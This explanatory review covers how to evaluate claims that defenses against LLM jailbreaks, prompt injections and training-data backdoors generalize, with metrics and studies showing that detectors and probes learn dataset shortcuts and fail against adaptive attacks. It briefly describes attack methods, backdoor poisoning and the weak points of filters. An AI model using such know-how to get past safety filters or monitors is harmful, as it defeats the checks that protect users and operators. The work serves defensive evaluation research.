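# How to read claims that defenses against jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors generalize

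## The attacks, the defenses and what a claim of generalization asserts

A large language model is a program that has learned to write text from a very large body of existing text. Companies train these models further to follow instructions and refuse some requests, then build them into chatbots, search tools and agents that read email or run code. People attack these systems, and many papers propose defenses. A defense is any measure for stopping an attack on an AI model. These papers often report that a defense "generalizes", meaning that it also works on attacks its developers did not use to build it.

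The claim matters because a released defense has to deal with attacks that did not exist when it was developed. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, holds that a defense's effectiveness depends on how it copes with unforeseen attacks as well as existing ones. But "generalizes" can describe anything from a modest result to a very ambitious one.

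### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors

A jailbreak is a user input that gets a model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a cinema's chatbot is trained not to reveal how films end, a user might jailbreak it by asking for a bedtime story in which a grandmother recounts a film's whole plot.

In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in data that a model processes divert it from its user's task to the attacker's. The user is often the victim. Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, give the example of a shop that uses a model to summarize product reviews. One reviewer adds a line telling the model to report that the product is very bad, and the model does so. The attack is possible because the model receives the shop's instruction and the reviews as one text, with no firm boundary between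 them. Vassilev and colleagues call this case "indirect" prompt injection because they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by the user.

A backdoor is behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. In the main experiments of *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers added prepared documents to the training text of several models, which then wrote gibberish after a certain string of characters and normal prose otherwise. Another backdoor in the same work made a model switch languages. Ordinary testing will usually miss such behavior because a tester who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

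A jailbreak attacker controls the conversation, a prompt injection attacker controls a document or web page, and a backdoor attacker controls part of the training process.

### Kinds of defense

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) sorts recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections into four groups. The simplest is prompting, in which the developer adds instructions or markers to the model's input, for instance by repeating the user's request after a block of untrusted data so that the request stays prominent. In another group, the developer trains the model on example attacks paired with the desired responses. Training-based defenses depend directly on generalization, since they assume that varied enough training attacks will teach the model to resist others.

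Filters leave the model unchanged and use a separate classifier to check its inputs or outputs. When the classifier flags something, the system substitutes a refusal. A probe is a small classifier that instead checks the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer. Hidden checks, the last of the four groups, depend on a secret. In one design, a test model is given a secret key and told to repeat it while ignoring the incoming data. If the model fails to repeat the key, the data probably contained instructions that diverted it.

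Developers can also design a system on the assumption that the model will sometimes follow an attacker, and limit what can happen next. Vassilev and colleagues mention systems that use several models with different permissions, and systems that let a model reach untrusted data only through narrow, well-defined interfaces. A model without permission to send email can't send any, however the attack is worded. For backdoors, the same taxonomy also lists filtering the training data, searching the model's internals for traces of a trigger, and watching for triggers while the model is in use.

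### The metrics

The numbers below are invented. A filter rates each input as high, medium or low suspicion. A tester sends it 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless inputs, and records which attacks would succeed if they reached the model.

| Filter's score | Attacks | Attacks that succeed if let through | Harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Medium | 15 | 6 | 180 |
| Low | 5 | 2 | 800 |
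| Total | 100 | 48 | 1,000 |

Suppose the operator blocks only inputs with a high score. The true-positive rate (TPR), the share of attacks that the filter flags, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless inputs that it flags, is 20 out of 1,000, or 2%. Of the 20 attacks that get past the filter, 8 succeed, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 8 of the 100 attacks, or 8%, compared with 48% without the filter. If the operator also blocks medium scores, the TPR rises to 95% and the ASR falls to 2%, but the FPR rises to 20%.

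The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random attack scores above a random harmless input, with a tie counting as half, so it does not depend on which threshold the operator chooses. An attack with a high score outranks 98% of the harmless inputs and ties with 2%, which gives 0.99. The same calculation gives 0.89 for a medium score and 0.40 for a low one. Weighted by the number of attacks, the AUROC is 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.89 + 0.05 × 0.40, or about 0.95. Both operators can quote that figure, although one of them inconveniences ten times as many harmless users as the other. Jia and colleagues object to papers that report only the AUROC, because a deployed filter has to work at one threshold and a high AUROC does not guarantee that the developer can find a good one.

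ASR also depends on whether the denominator counts attempts or goals. If the 100 attacks were five tries at each of 20 goals, and the 8 successes fell on 7 different goals, the ASR is 8% of attempts but 35% of goals. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published rates usually count goals rather than attacks, despite the name, and that papers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of K tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a goal with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance over 392 tries.

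That number of tries comes from a real comparison, in which a paper reported an ASR of 89% for its new attack and 31% for an older one. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the new attack's figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the older attack's on a single response. They also sent 160 undisguised requests to the model Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. An earlier study that sent each request once had reported 31%. The two studies used different judges of success, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that repeated tries alone can account for much of an attack's success.

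### A claim with five blanks

A claim of generalization becomes checkable once it has the following form:

*Developers built the defense on attacks S. Testers tried it on attacks T, for an attacker with knowledge K and budget B, and measured the outcome by M.*

S covers everything that shaped the defense, including examples the developers used only to choose a threshold or pick the best version. T is the set of attacks used to compute the reported score, and its distance from S is what matters. K and B belong to the threat model, which states the attacker's knowledge, access and resources. For K, Nasr and colleagues distinguish an attacker who can inspect the whole model, one who can send inputs and see the model's numerical scores, and one who sees only the finished output. K also includes knowledge of the defense itself. B includes tries, computing power and human hours. M should name the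 metric, its denominator and the person or system that decides whether an attack succeeded.

Chouldechova and colleagues propose a similar practice for any ASR. They define a threat model by three items: the criteria for success, the distribution of goals that test requests come from, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They are concerned with comparing ASRs, which doesn't require S. A claim of generalization does require it, because without S nobody can tell whether anything in T was new.

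*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) illustrates how to fill in the blanks. It presents a detector that reads a model's intermediate layers and aims for a single strategy that generalizes across attacks. S contains only harmless prompts and openly malicious ones, with no jailbreaks. The paper suggests AdvBench, a public collection, for the malicious prompts. T consists of several kinds of jailbreak, all made from AdvBench requests and tried on two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. For K, at least one of the attacks is adaptive, meaning that the testers designed or optimized it against this particular defense. B is the number of optimization steps and tries that the attacks had, and M includes AUROC, TPR and FPR. The claim is stronger than most in one respect, since the detector never saw a jailbreak during development.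 But if the malicious prompts in S also come from AdvBench, the claim is narrower, because the test covers familiar requests in new disguises and provides less evidence about new requests.

### What "unseen" can mean

The word "unseen" usually obscures how far T is from S. Suppose the cinema chatbot's developers built a filter using bedtime-story jailbreaks from one public collection. A tester could then count any of the following as unseen, listed roughly in order of difficulty for the filter.

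| What is new | In the cinema example | What the defense can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An example | Another bedtime story from the same collection | Nearly everything: method, topic, style, source |
| A rewording | A known story with a grandfather in place of the grandmother | The method and the request |
| A harmful request | A bedtime story that draws out a secret discount code | The method |
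| An attack family | A different kind of trick for getting the same ending | The topic, and often the style of the dataset |
| A dataset | Attacks and harmless inputs that other people collected | The general type of threat |
| A model | The same defense on a different chatbot | The attacks, if the tester reuses them |
| An application | A ticket-booking agent that reads customers' email | Very little |

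An attack family is a set of attacks that work in the same way, not just rewordings of one attack. Telling a new family from a rewording takes judgment, and an author who applies a loose standard can count a rewording as a new family.

The order is only approximate. A new dataset of known attacks may be easier to handle than a single new attack family. But a new dataset also tends to differ in several ways at once, such as length, topic and formatting, and detectors often do worse on a whole held-out dataset than on a random held-out share of familiar ones. How hard it is to generalize to a new model depends on the defense. A filter that takes only text as input may be barely affected, but a probe uses the activations of one particular model, so its developers normally have to train a new one for the next model.

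A paper can test generalization broadly in one respect and not at all in another. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) selects combinations of defenses on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and then tests them on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with requests from another benchmark. The combination it recommends for security-critical uses cut the ASR by 100.0% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini, and the paper concludes that its recommendations generalize beyond the earlier models and attack queries. That conclusion is fair for new models and requests, but the test used the paper's five representative attack methods, so it doesn't show whether the defenses generalize to other methods. Results on harmless prompts matter as much. The combination wrongly flagged 7.6% of them on GPT-5.4-mini and 8.0% on Gemini, while the undefended models refused none.

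### Average performance and the worst case

Every row of the table describes a test on inputs that differ from the development set, with the score averaged over those inputs. Machine-learning researchers call good performance on such tests robustness to distribution shift. Security is a different problem because an opponent chooses the input after the defense is in place and looks for one that defeats it.

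Let f(x) equal 1 if input x defeats the defense and 0 if it does not. A test set draws inputs with probabilities q(x), and its ASR estimates the average of f(x), which is the sum of q(x)·f(x) over all inputs. An attacker who can use any input in a set A, and who searches well enough, obtains the maximum of f(x) over A. The average over inputs drawn from A can't exceed that maximum, so a proof that no input in A works also implies an ASR of zero on every test set drawn from A. But a low average doesn't imply that the maximum is 0. A defense with an average of one failure in 10,000 still has a maximum of 1, and an attacker who finds a working input can reuse it and share it.

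Finding an attack that works may take little skill. If each try succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000 and tries are independent, blind guessing has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once within 10,000 tries and a more than 99% chance within 50,000. Attackers who learn from each refusal should need fewer tries.

Good averages also mislead because a defense can score well on a fixed test set through a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the test data but has nothing to do with the attack itself. For example, if most jailbreaks in a collection are long, a filter that blocks long prompts will score well. The shortcut may survive a natural change of data by luck, but an attacker has every reason to break it and can do so by writing a short jailbreak.

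Researchers found this gap in image recognition years before language models became the main target. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) observes that even when a system is more accurate than humans, an adversary can often reduce it to random guessing with small changes to the input, and concludes that robustness is a separate measure of progress from performance. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that a worst-case result holds only for a defined set of changes, and natural shifts are not confined to that set. For example, a system that withstands every tiny change to an image may still fail on photos taken in fog.

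Most published tests of language-model defenses measure average performance. Nasr and colleagues criticize the common practice of testing a new defense on a static test set, a collection of attacks that earlier researchers gathered and nobody adapted to that defense. When they adapted attacks to 12 published defenses, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. They still see some use for filters that stop only unsophisticated attacks. An average is a reasonable guide for an operator who faces many careless attackers and loses little each time one succeeds, but a poor one where a single success does serious harm.

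### Why no agreed test exists

If everyone used the same T, K, B and M, readers could compare defenses directly. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why this is so hard with language models. They again compare them with image recognition, where researchers settled on a standard problem. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label, and researchers measured accuracy on a known test set. Even that "toy" problem, as they call it, remains largely unsolved.

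Defenses are harder to evaluate for language models. "Harmful" output has no formal definition, so testers commonly ask another language model to judge it, and a defense whose filter resembles the judge can earn a near-perfect score while missing the same harmful outputs as the judge. The set of allowed attacks has no natural limit, since any text might produce a forbidden answer. Some successful attacks are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful passage supplied in the prompt, and don't expose a new weakness. Attackers may also be able to retrain the model, and the strongest attacks often come from skilled people whose effort is hard to standardize.

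Two of the difficulties directly concern the word "unseen". Developers train language models on text from much of the internet and rarely disclose exactly which text, so an outsider usually cannot establish that a test attack was new to the model. Companies also update their closed models without notice, so a second team may unknowingly test a different system than the first team did.

The obstacles to testing vary with the attack. A successful attack is easier to define for many prompt injections than for jailbreaks, because a tester can check, for example, whether the agent sent an unauthorized email. But the test needs a realistic simulated workplace, which is expensive to build. For backdoors, a rigorous experiment requires training models from scratch with and without the planted data, and a single training run for a leading model can cost millions of dollars.

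Researchers have responded by proposing several measures instead of one. *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge", 2026), a survey, proposes 7 metrics for jailbreak attacks, 3 for defenses and 4 for the judges that score them. Nasr and colleagues found no common procedure among the 12 defenses they studied, so they followed each original paper's set-up. They warn that the resulting numbers may not be comparable across defenses.

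Rando and colleagues consider several objections to their pessimism. One is that the field has moved from artificial exercises to real security, which was always going to be messier. Another is that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than image attacks, because some content should never appear in any context. They answer that an attacker can split a forbidden question into innocent-looking parts, which makes "never" hard to define and test. A third objection is that newer models are plainly harder to attack. They concede that this may be true of the average case but maintain that the worst case has barely improved. This concession makes their argument milder than the paper's current title, which includes the words *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. An earlier workshop version was more modestly titled *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*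 (2025). For scientific work, both versions recommend narrower problems with formal definitions, and the later one gives jailbreaks limited to a fixed-length prefix as an example.

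## Random splits compared with whole datasets held out

Researchers who report near-perfect detection of jailbreaks or prompt injections often rely on a random split. They pool their prompts, shuffle them, train a classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. In five-fold cross-validation, they train and test five times, holding out a different fifth of the pool each time. They test each classifier only on prompts it wasn't trained on, but those prompts come from the same collections as its training prompts.

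That matters because researchers often take their attacks from one source and their harmless text from another. Suppose the cinema's developers train a filter on a collection of bedtime-story jailbreaks and an archive of customers' emails. Every email opens with a greeting and no jailbreak does. A filter that flags any text without a greeting will get a perfect score on a random split, because the test emails have greetings too. In use, it will block customers who ask a question without a greeting and let through a jailbreak that opens with one.

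The problem is worst when a dataset contains only attacks or only harmless text, because any feature that identifies the dataset then reveals the label. More generally, if a fraction m of a dataset's prompts are attacks, someone who knows only which dataset a prompt came from can guess the more common label and be right max(m, 1 − m) of the time. That is 100% for an all-attack dataset and 50% for an evenly mixed one.

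*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) gives an extreme example from a common design in which researchers encode only the harmful prompts, for instance by shifting letters, and leave the harmless ones in plain English. A simple statistic that doesn't depend on the text's meaning separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.997 or higher. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a probe on an early layer of a model separated two collections of harmless text from each other (AUROC 0.866) better than it separated harmful from harmless requests (0.643).

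Near-copies of training prompts in the test set can also inflate scores on random splits. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a classifier scored 100% on a random split in which 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. It scored 75.5% when the test consisted mostly of attack types left out of training.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

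*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) is the most detailed study of this problem. Fomin combined 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. The prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and attempts to extract a secret password, along with ordinary emails and instructions. Fomin merged two password-game datasets that used the same set-up, which left 17 for the main test: six with only attacks, five with only harmless text and six mixed.

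The detectors were probes. For each prompt, Fomin recorded a model's internal activations at the end of the user's message and trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds up weighted inputs, to predict whether the prompt was malicious. Fomin then compared cross-validation with leave-one-dataset-out testing. If the datasets are D₁ to D_K, the score for dataset i is

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ).

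Holding out each of K datasets in turn requires training K classifiers. Machine-learning researchers had already used this procedure in other fields before Fomin applied it to attack detection.

On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 with whole datasets held out, a gap of 8.4 points. Six of the datasets come with a test portion set aside by their creators, but the AUROC on those portions was 0.997, so they didn't reveal the drop either. The gap between cross-validation and held-out datasets was 8.0 points on Gemma-3-27B, 15.4 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 16.5 on Qwen-3.5-2B. Fomin chose which layer to read in these three models by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so their held-out scores may be slightly too high.

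The overall AUROC is still fairly high at 0.912, but performance varies widely between datasets. The table gives some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B at the default threshold.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Prompts classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in the output of an agent's tools | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% |
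| BIPIA | Mostly injections in emails, tables and code | 63.1% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with added context | 42.8% |
| Dolly | Ordinary instructions | 99.6% |
| Enron | Ordinary business emails | 82.6% |

HarmBench contains only attacks, and the probe missed more than half of them. It also flagged 17.4% of the harmless Enron emails, but when other Enron emails were in the training data, it classified 99.2% of the official test emails correctly. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, yet their results differ by 48 points, so a good score on one dataset is weak evidence of a good score on another with the same kind of attack.

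The results also varied by model and with small design choices. With InjecAgent held out of training, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of its attacks, while a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B trained on the same datasets detected none. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading the activations a few tokens later (a token is a word or piece of a word) raised the HarmBench result from 42.8% to 65.0% and lowered the LLMail result from 71.4% to 29.1%. Cross-validation scores were above 0.99 for all four models, so a developer who looked only at those scores would miss these differences.

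The datasets with a single label don't account for the whole gap. When Fomin looked only at the mixed datasets, leaving out BIPIA because 95% of it is attacks, average accuracy on the other five still fell by 12.5 points. The pooled AUROC of 0.912 ranks together scores from 17 separately trained classifiers, whose scales may not match, so some of the drop may come from pooling. The results for individual datasets don't have this problem, and they show the failures most clearly.

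### Whether dataset shortcuts explain the gap

Fomin trained another classifier to guess which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. Its accuracy was 89.1% using the model's activations directly and 96.6% using features from a sparse autoencoder, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. A sparse autoencoder rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each stands for one recognizable concept.

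Fomin lists each dataset's size and share of attacks, so we can estimate how well a detector could do by knowing only which dataset each prompt came from. Guessing the more common label in each dataset would be right for about 90% of the 105,000 prompts. Scoring each prompt by its dataset's share of attacks would give an AUROC of about 0.97. A detector could therefore get most of the way to 0.996 in cross-validation without any information about what an attack is.

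That doesn't prove that the probes worked this way, and Fomin's attempt to trace the shortcuts produced a puzzle. For each feature j, Fomin compared its weight in the full classifier, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i was left out, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾, and took the worst case:

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A value near 1 means the feature keeps its weight whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a dataset shortcut if the value was below 0.5, meaning it lost at least half its weight when some dataset was absent. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features on Llama-3.1-8B were shortcuts, as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B. On Llama, the share of features counted as shortcuts rises from 14% to 56% as the cutoff moves from 0.3 to 0.7.

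Removing these features changed the AUROC by only 0.1 point, apparently because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap.

Fomin also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in the held-out score, in points |
|---|---|
| Training that penalizes information about the dataset | +0.4 |
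| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best predict the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight, in proportion to 1/size | −1.0 |
| A milder version, in proportion to 1/√size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and harmless prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Deleting the shortcut features | +0.7 |

None of the remedies came close to closing the gap. The failure of the second is the most informative. Deleting 16 random directions changed the score by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry some information about attacks. The second remedy's effect varied widely between datasets, raising detection by 21.4 points on LLMail and lowering it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. Fomin tuned the remedies reasonably but not exhaustively, so a better version of one might still work.

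Fomin works for Zenity, a security company, and the paper compares its probe favorably with two free detectors from Meta. Commercial interest could have influenced that comparison, but it is less likely to explain the main result, which counts against the kind of detector Fomin built.

Fomin lists other limits. The test measures performance on different data, with no attacker trying to evade the probe. Probes need access to a model's internals, which companies with closed models don't give to outsiders. The result also depends on which datasets a researcher includes. If two of them resemble each other, leaving out one is an easy test because the other remains in training. AdvBench and HarmBench are such a pair. When Fomin left out both at once, average accuracy on harmful requests fell from about 71% to 45%. Leaving out similar datasets together is a step towards holding out whole attack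 families.

Datasets can even share prompts. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) trained detectors on each of four datasets and tested them on each of the other three, giving 12 combinations. Two of the datasets contained some of the same texts, so the paper also reports averages without the two affected combinations. In Fomin's collection, the only exact copies across datasets were harmless prompts.

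### How large the drop is elsewhere

Other studies also find a drop, but its size varies. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) presents a detector whose F1 score fell 4 to 8 points when it was trained on one dataset and tested on others. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A simpler classifier in the same study fell 14 points in one case, from 93.1 to 79.1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared filter models on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 that the researchers wrote themselves. Every filter did worse on the new prompts, by at least 6.5 points. The developers may have trained the filters on the public prompts, or the new prompts may have been harder.

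Some developers now test on whole held-out datasets but still take their main figure from a random split. *Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a company's report on its own detector, gives a headline F1 of about 98.6% in each fold, from a random split of 12,111 prompts from 16 benchmarks. It includes a leave-one-dataset-out test as a diagnostic, and the detector scores far below the average on one dataset built around role-play. The developers also shuffled the labels to check that the detector had not memorized individual prompts. The detector passed, but that check can't reveal a dataset shortcut, because a shortcut predicts the real labels and fails on shuffled ones just as a sound feature would.

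Users of a finished detector usually can't retrain it with a dataset left out, but if they know what data its developers used, they can test it on other data. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released prompt injection detectors this way, using data from BIPIA and from two simulated workplaces for AI agents, AgentDojo and τ-bench. There was almost no correlation between the detectors' ranks on BIPIA and their ranks on AgentDojo (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation).

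With its threshold set to flag 1% of the harmless inputs in each test, the detector PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA, the best result of all, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Liu searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 inputs from BIPIA. None of the attacks in Liu's main test were among them, because BIPIA divides its attacks into a training half and a test half. The test was clean by the usual rules, but both halves come from the same source and appear in the same kinds of emails and tables, so the 95.1% is a result on familiar data.

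PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, though only as short prompts. Liu placed all 62 inside product names in τ-bench, where PIGuard caught 52.1% of the inputs with an attack from its training data and 55.8% of those with one of the nine other attacks. Training on an attack's wording gave no advantage when the surrounding text was unfamiliar. The best detector on both agent benchmarks, Horizon-Labs, caught 82.2% of attacks on AgentDojo and 100.0% on τ-bench. Liu found no overlap between those tests and the training sources that could be checked, but Horizon-Labs's developers had trained it on similar documents and tool outputs with planted instructions. On BIPIA it caught only 37.7%. Liu concludes that detectors work on inputs whose form resembles their training inputs. The evidence is good but narrow, because only two of the fifteen developers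 published enough about their training data for an audit.

### What the probes had learned

Fomin measured the gap but could not identify its cause. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) investigated the cause in *False Sense of Security* by changing the test prompts in controlled ways. They trained probes on the last layer of seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. When they combined one malicious and one harmless dataset and split them at random, accuracy was above 98% in every case.

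The harder test used probes trained on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and one of two malicious datasets, then tested them on three datasets they had not seen. The paper describes the drops in accuracy as 15 to 99 points, but accuracy fell by only 4 to 21 points on Dolly, which is harmless, and by 56 to 99 on the malicious prompts of HarmBench and AdvBench. One probe on Llama-3.1-70B went from 99.4% to 0.5% on HarmBench and 0.4% on AdvBench, which means it labeled nearly every harmful request as harmless. These accuracies were measured at one fixed threshold, so the probes might have detected more of the harmful requests at a different one.

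On random splits, a classifier that used only the words and short phrases in a prompt reached accuracies between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%. A high score on such a split is therefore weak evidence that a probe uses a model's internal representation of harm rather than the wording of the prompt.

They then had GPT-4o remove the harm from malicious prompts while keeping the grammar, so that a request for instructions to make a bomb became one about bread. The probes correctly classified only 8% to 37% of these cleaned prompts as harmless and flagged the rest. Next, GPT-4o rephrased the cleaned prompts so that they no longer had the typical form of an instruction in the malicious datasets. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The content was harmless both times, so the probes must have responded largely to the phrasing. The probes also responded to alarming words, wrongly flagging 40%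 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program).

The models did much better than the probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The information was evidently available in the models, but the probes had learned an easier way to separate their training data.

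The training sets were small, with at most 500 prompts from each dataset, and none included harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, so a probe trained on better data might learn something else. GPT-4o's substitutions also produced some odd sentences, and the rephrasing may have made these more natural as well as less instruction-like.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), an independent researcher's study of four model families, gives some support for that possibility. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest itself, where safe and unsafe prompts use the same alarming words, and tested them only on types of prompt left out of training. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC, so they had learned more than vocabulary. On prompts from other sources, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the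 probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Better training data helped, but the probes still responded partly to the appearance of harm.

### Shortcuts that all the datasets share

Holding out a dataset exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on that dataset. If attacks are longer than harmless prompts in every dataset, a detector that measures length will pass the test whichever dataset is held out.

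Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a case like this in AgentDojo, which simulates a bank, an office, Slack and a travel agency. Researchers commonly train a probe to distinguish the moment when an agent has just read an injection from other moments in the same attacked conversation. But injections in AgentDojo arrive at predictable moments and usually add text. Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier from seven numbers that described only position in the conversation and text length. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications included in training. In applications left out of training, it was still 0.91 to 0.96, because the same people had built all four in the same way.

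Kale and Vishwanath then tested the probes on two kinds of harder harmless cases: a "clean twin", which was the same moment of the same task without the injection, and a harmless notice in the injection's formatting. In familiar applications, standard probes on six models flagged a median of 80% of the twins and 98% of the notices. Adding such cases to the training data removed the shortcut, and the medians fell to 17% and 11%. In new applications, the retrained probes' medians were even lower, at 6% and 10%, but the probes also missed more attacks. At the default threshold, they flagged only 58% of the injections written as plain text, compared with 95% for the standard probes.

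### A defense that moved between datasets

Some defenses still work when the data changes. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Adding an image to a harmful request can make such a model comply when it would otherwise refuse. The paper's defense, JRS-Rem, edits the model's activations to undo this effect.

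The researchers took 50 harmful inputs that a model had answered and 50 that it had refused, and averaged the activations of each group. They subtracted the refused average from the answered average and scaled the result to length 1 to get a "jailbreak direction", d. For a new input, the defense computes the activations with and without the image. The difference, Δh, is the image's effect, and s = Δh·d is the part of that effect that points towards a jailbreak. If s is more than 0.2 times the length of Δh, the defense replaces the activations h with h − s·d. It does this separately at each layer.

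Wei and colleagues tested whether the direction depends on the dataset used to compute it. They computed a direction from each of three datasets of harmful requests and applied each direction to all three, leaving the inputs used to compute it out of the test. The figures are attack success rates on the model LLaVA-1.5-7B.

| Tested on | No defense | Direction from HADES | Direction from MM-SafetyBench | Direction from RedTeam2K |
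|---|---|---|---|---|
| HADES | 84.9% | 12.4% | 13.2% | 13.6% |
| MM-SafetyBench | 81.4% | 11.7% | 10.1% | 10.8% |
| RedTeam2K | 49.8% | 21.9% | 20.5% | 20.2% |

On each dataset, its own direction worked best, but the directions from other datasets were at most 1.7 points worse. That gap is far smaller than the drops found by Fomin and by Wang and colleagues. With the HADES direction, LLaVA's scores were unchanged on two benchmarks of ordinary questions and half a point lower on a third, so the benefit did not come from making the model refuse everything.

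The design may partly explain the difference. Both groups of 50 were harmful requests from the same dataset, so the source of a request gave no clue to its group. Fomin's probes had to separate attacks from harmless text that often came from a different source. The two groups could still have differed in topic, but a second test makes this less worrying. Directions computed from a single category of harm in HADES, such as financial harm or violence, were on average at most 1.8 points worse than the usual direction on the other four categories.

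The test between datasets changed little except the source of the harmful requests. All nine combinations used the same 7-billion-parameter model and openly harmful text. In all three datasets, each image combined a computer-generated picture with an image of the harmful keywords. The result is good evidence that the direction is not specific to the requests in one dataset, but it provides no evidence about other kinds of image or attack. About one in five RedTeam2K attacks still succeeded, whichever direction the researchers used.

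Wei and colleagues varied more in another experiment, which used directions computed from HADES for each model. When they made the text harmless and put the harmful content only in the image, attacks from HADES succeeded 35.3% of the time against LLaVA with the defense, nearly three times the rate for openly harmful text. The rates for two other models with the defense were 9.2% and 3.6%.

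## Reworded attacks compared with whole attack families held out

A new dataset can still contain old attacks. If the cinema's developers test their filter on another cinema's bedtime-story jailbreaks, they learn whether it can handle new films and a new writing style, but not a new trick. Leave-one-family-out testing checks for this by applying Fomin's procedure to attack families instead of datasets, leaving out every example of one family at a time. The value of the result depends on how the testers divided the attacks into families.

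### What makes two attacks different in kind

Attacks can differ in their mechanism, the reason they work. For example, one attack presents a forbidden request as fiction, while another adds a string of odd characters that makes the model more likely to comply. Attacks can also differ in their template (the fixed text around the request), the program or model that generated them, the harmful request itself, the language, and the channel (the route into the model, such as a chat message, an email or an image).

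An attack belongs to a new family only if it uses a new mechanism, so translating a bedtime-story jailbreak into French doesn't create a new family. But researchers group mechanisms in different ways. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sorts jailbreaks into three families. Manual jailbreaks use role-play, hypothetical framing and similar devices in ordinary language. Optimization-based jailbreaks come from a program that searches for text that defeats the model. A mixed family includes prompts that a language model writes and revises, as well as prompts built from ciphers or code. One could reasonably split this last family, since decoding a cipher is quite a different task from reading a polite rewording. Benchmark papers often list attacks by name instead. The *HarmBench* paper (2024) compares 18 attack methods, three of which are versions of a single algorithm. A researcher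 who counts names will report more families than one who counts mechanisms, even if both use the same prompts.

Developers can settle some of these cases by training a defense on attack A alone and testing it on attack B. If it does as well on B as a version trained on B, then A and B are one family for that defense, however different they look. Attacks that seem unrelated may depend on the same change inside the model, and a defense that counters that change is right to treat them alike. The grouping can therefore differ between a text filter and a probe.

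### How a held-out set can overlap with the training set

Yin and colleagues observe that many jailbreaks keep the harmful goal and change only how the prompt expresses it. A held-out family may therefore consist of new wrappers around requests already seen in training, and a defense that recognizes those requests will do well without learning anything about wrappers. Each of the other properties can also overlap between the training and held-out attacks.

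| Property | How the two sets can share it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
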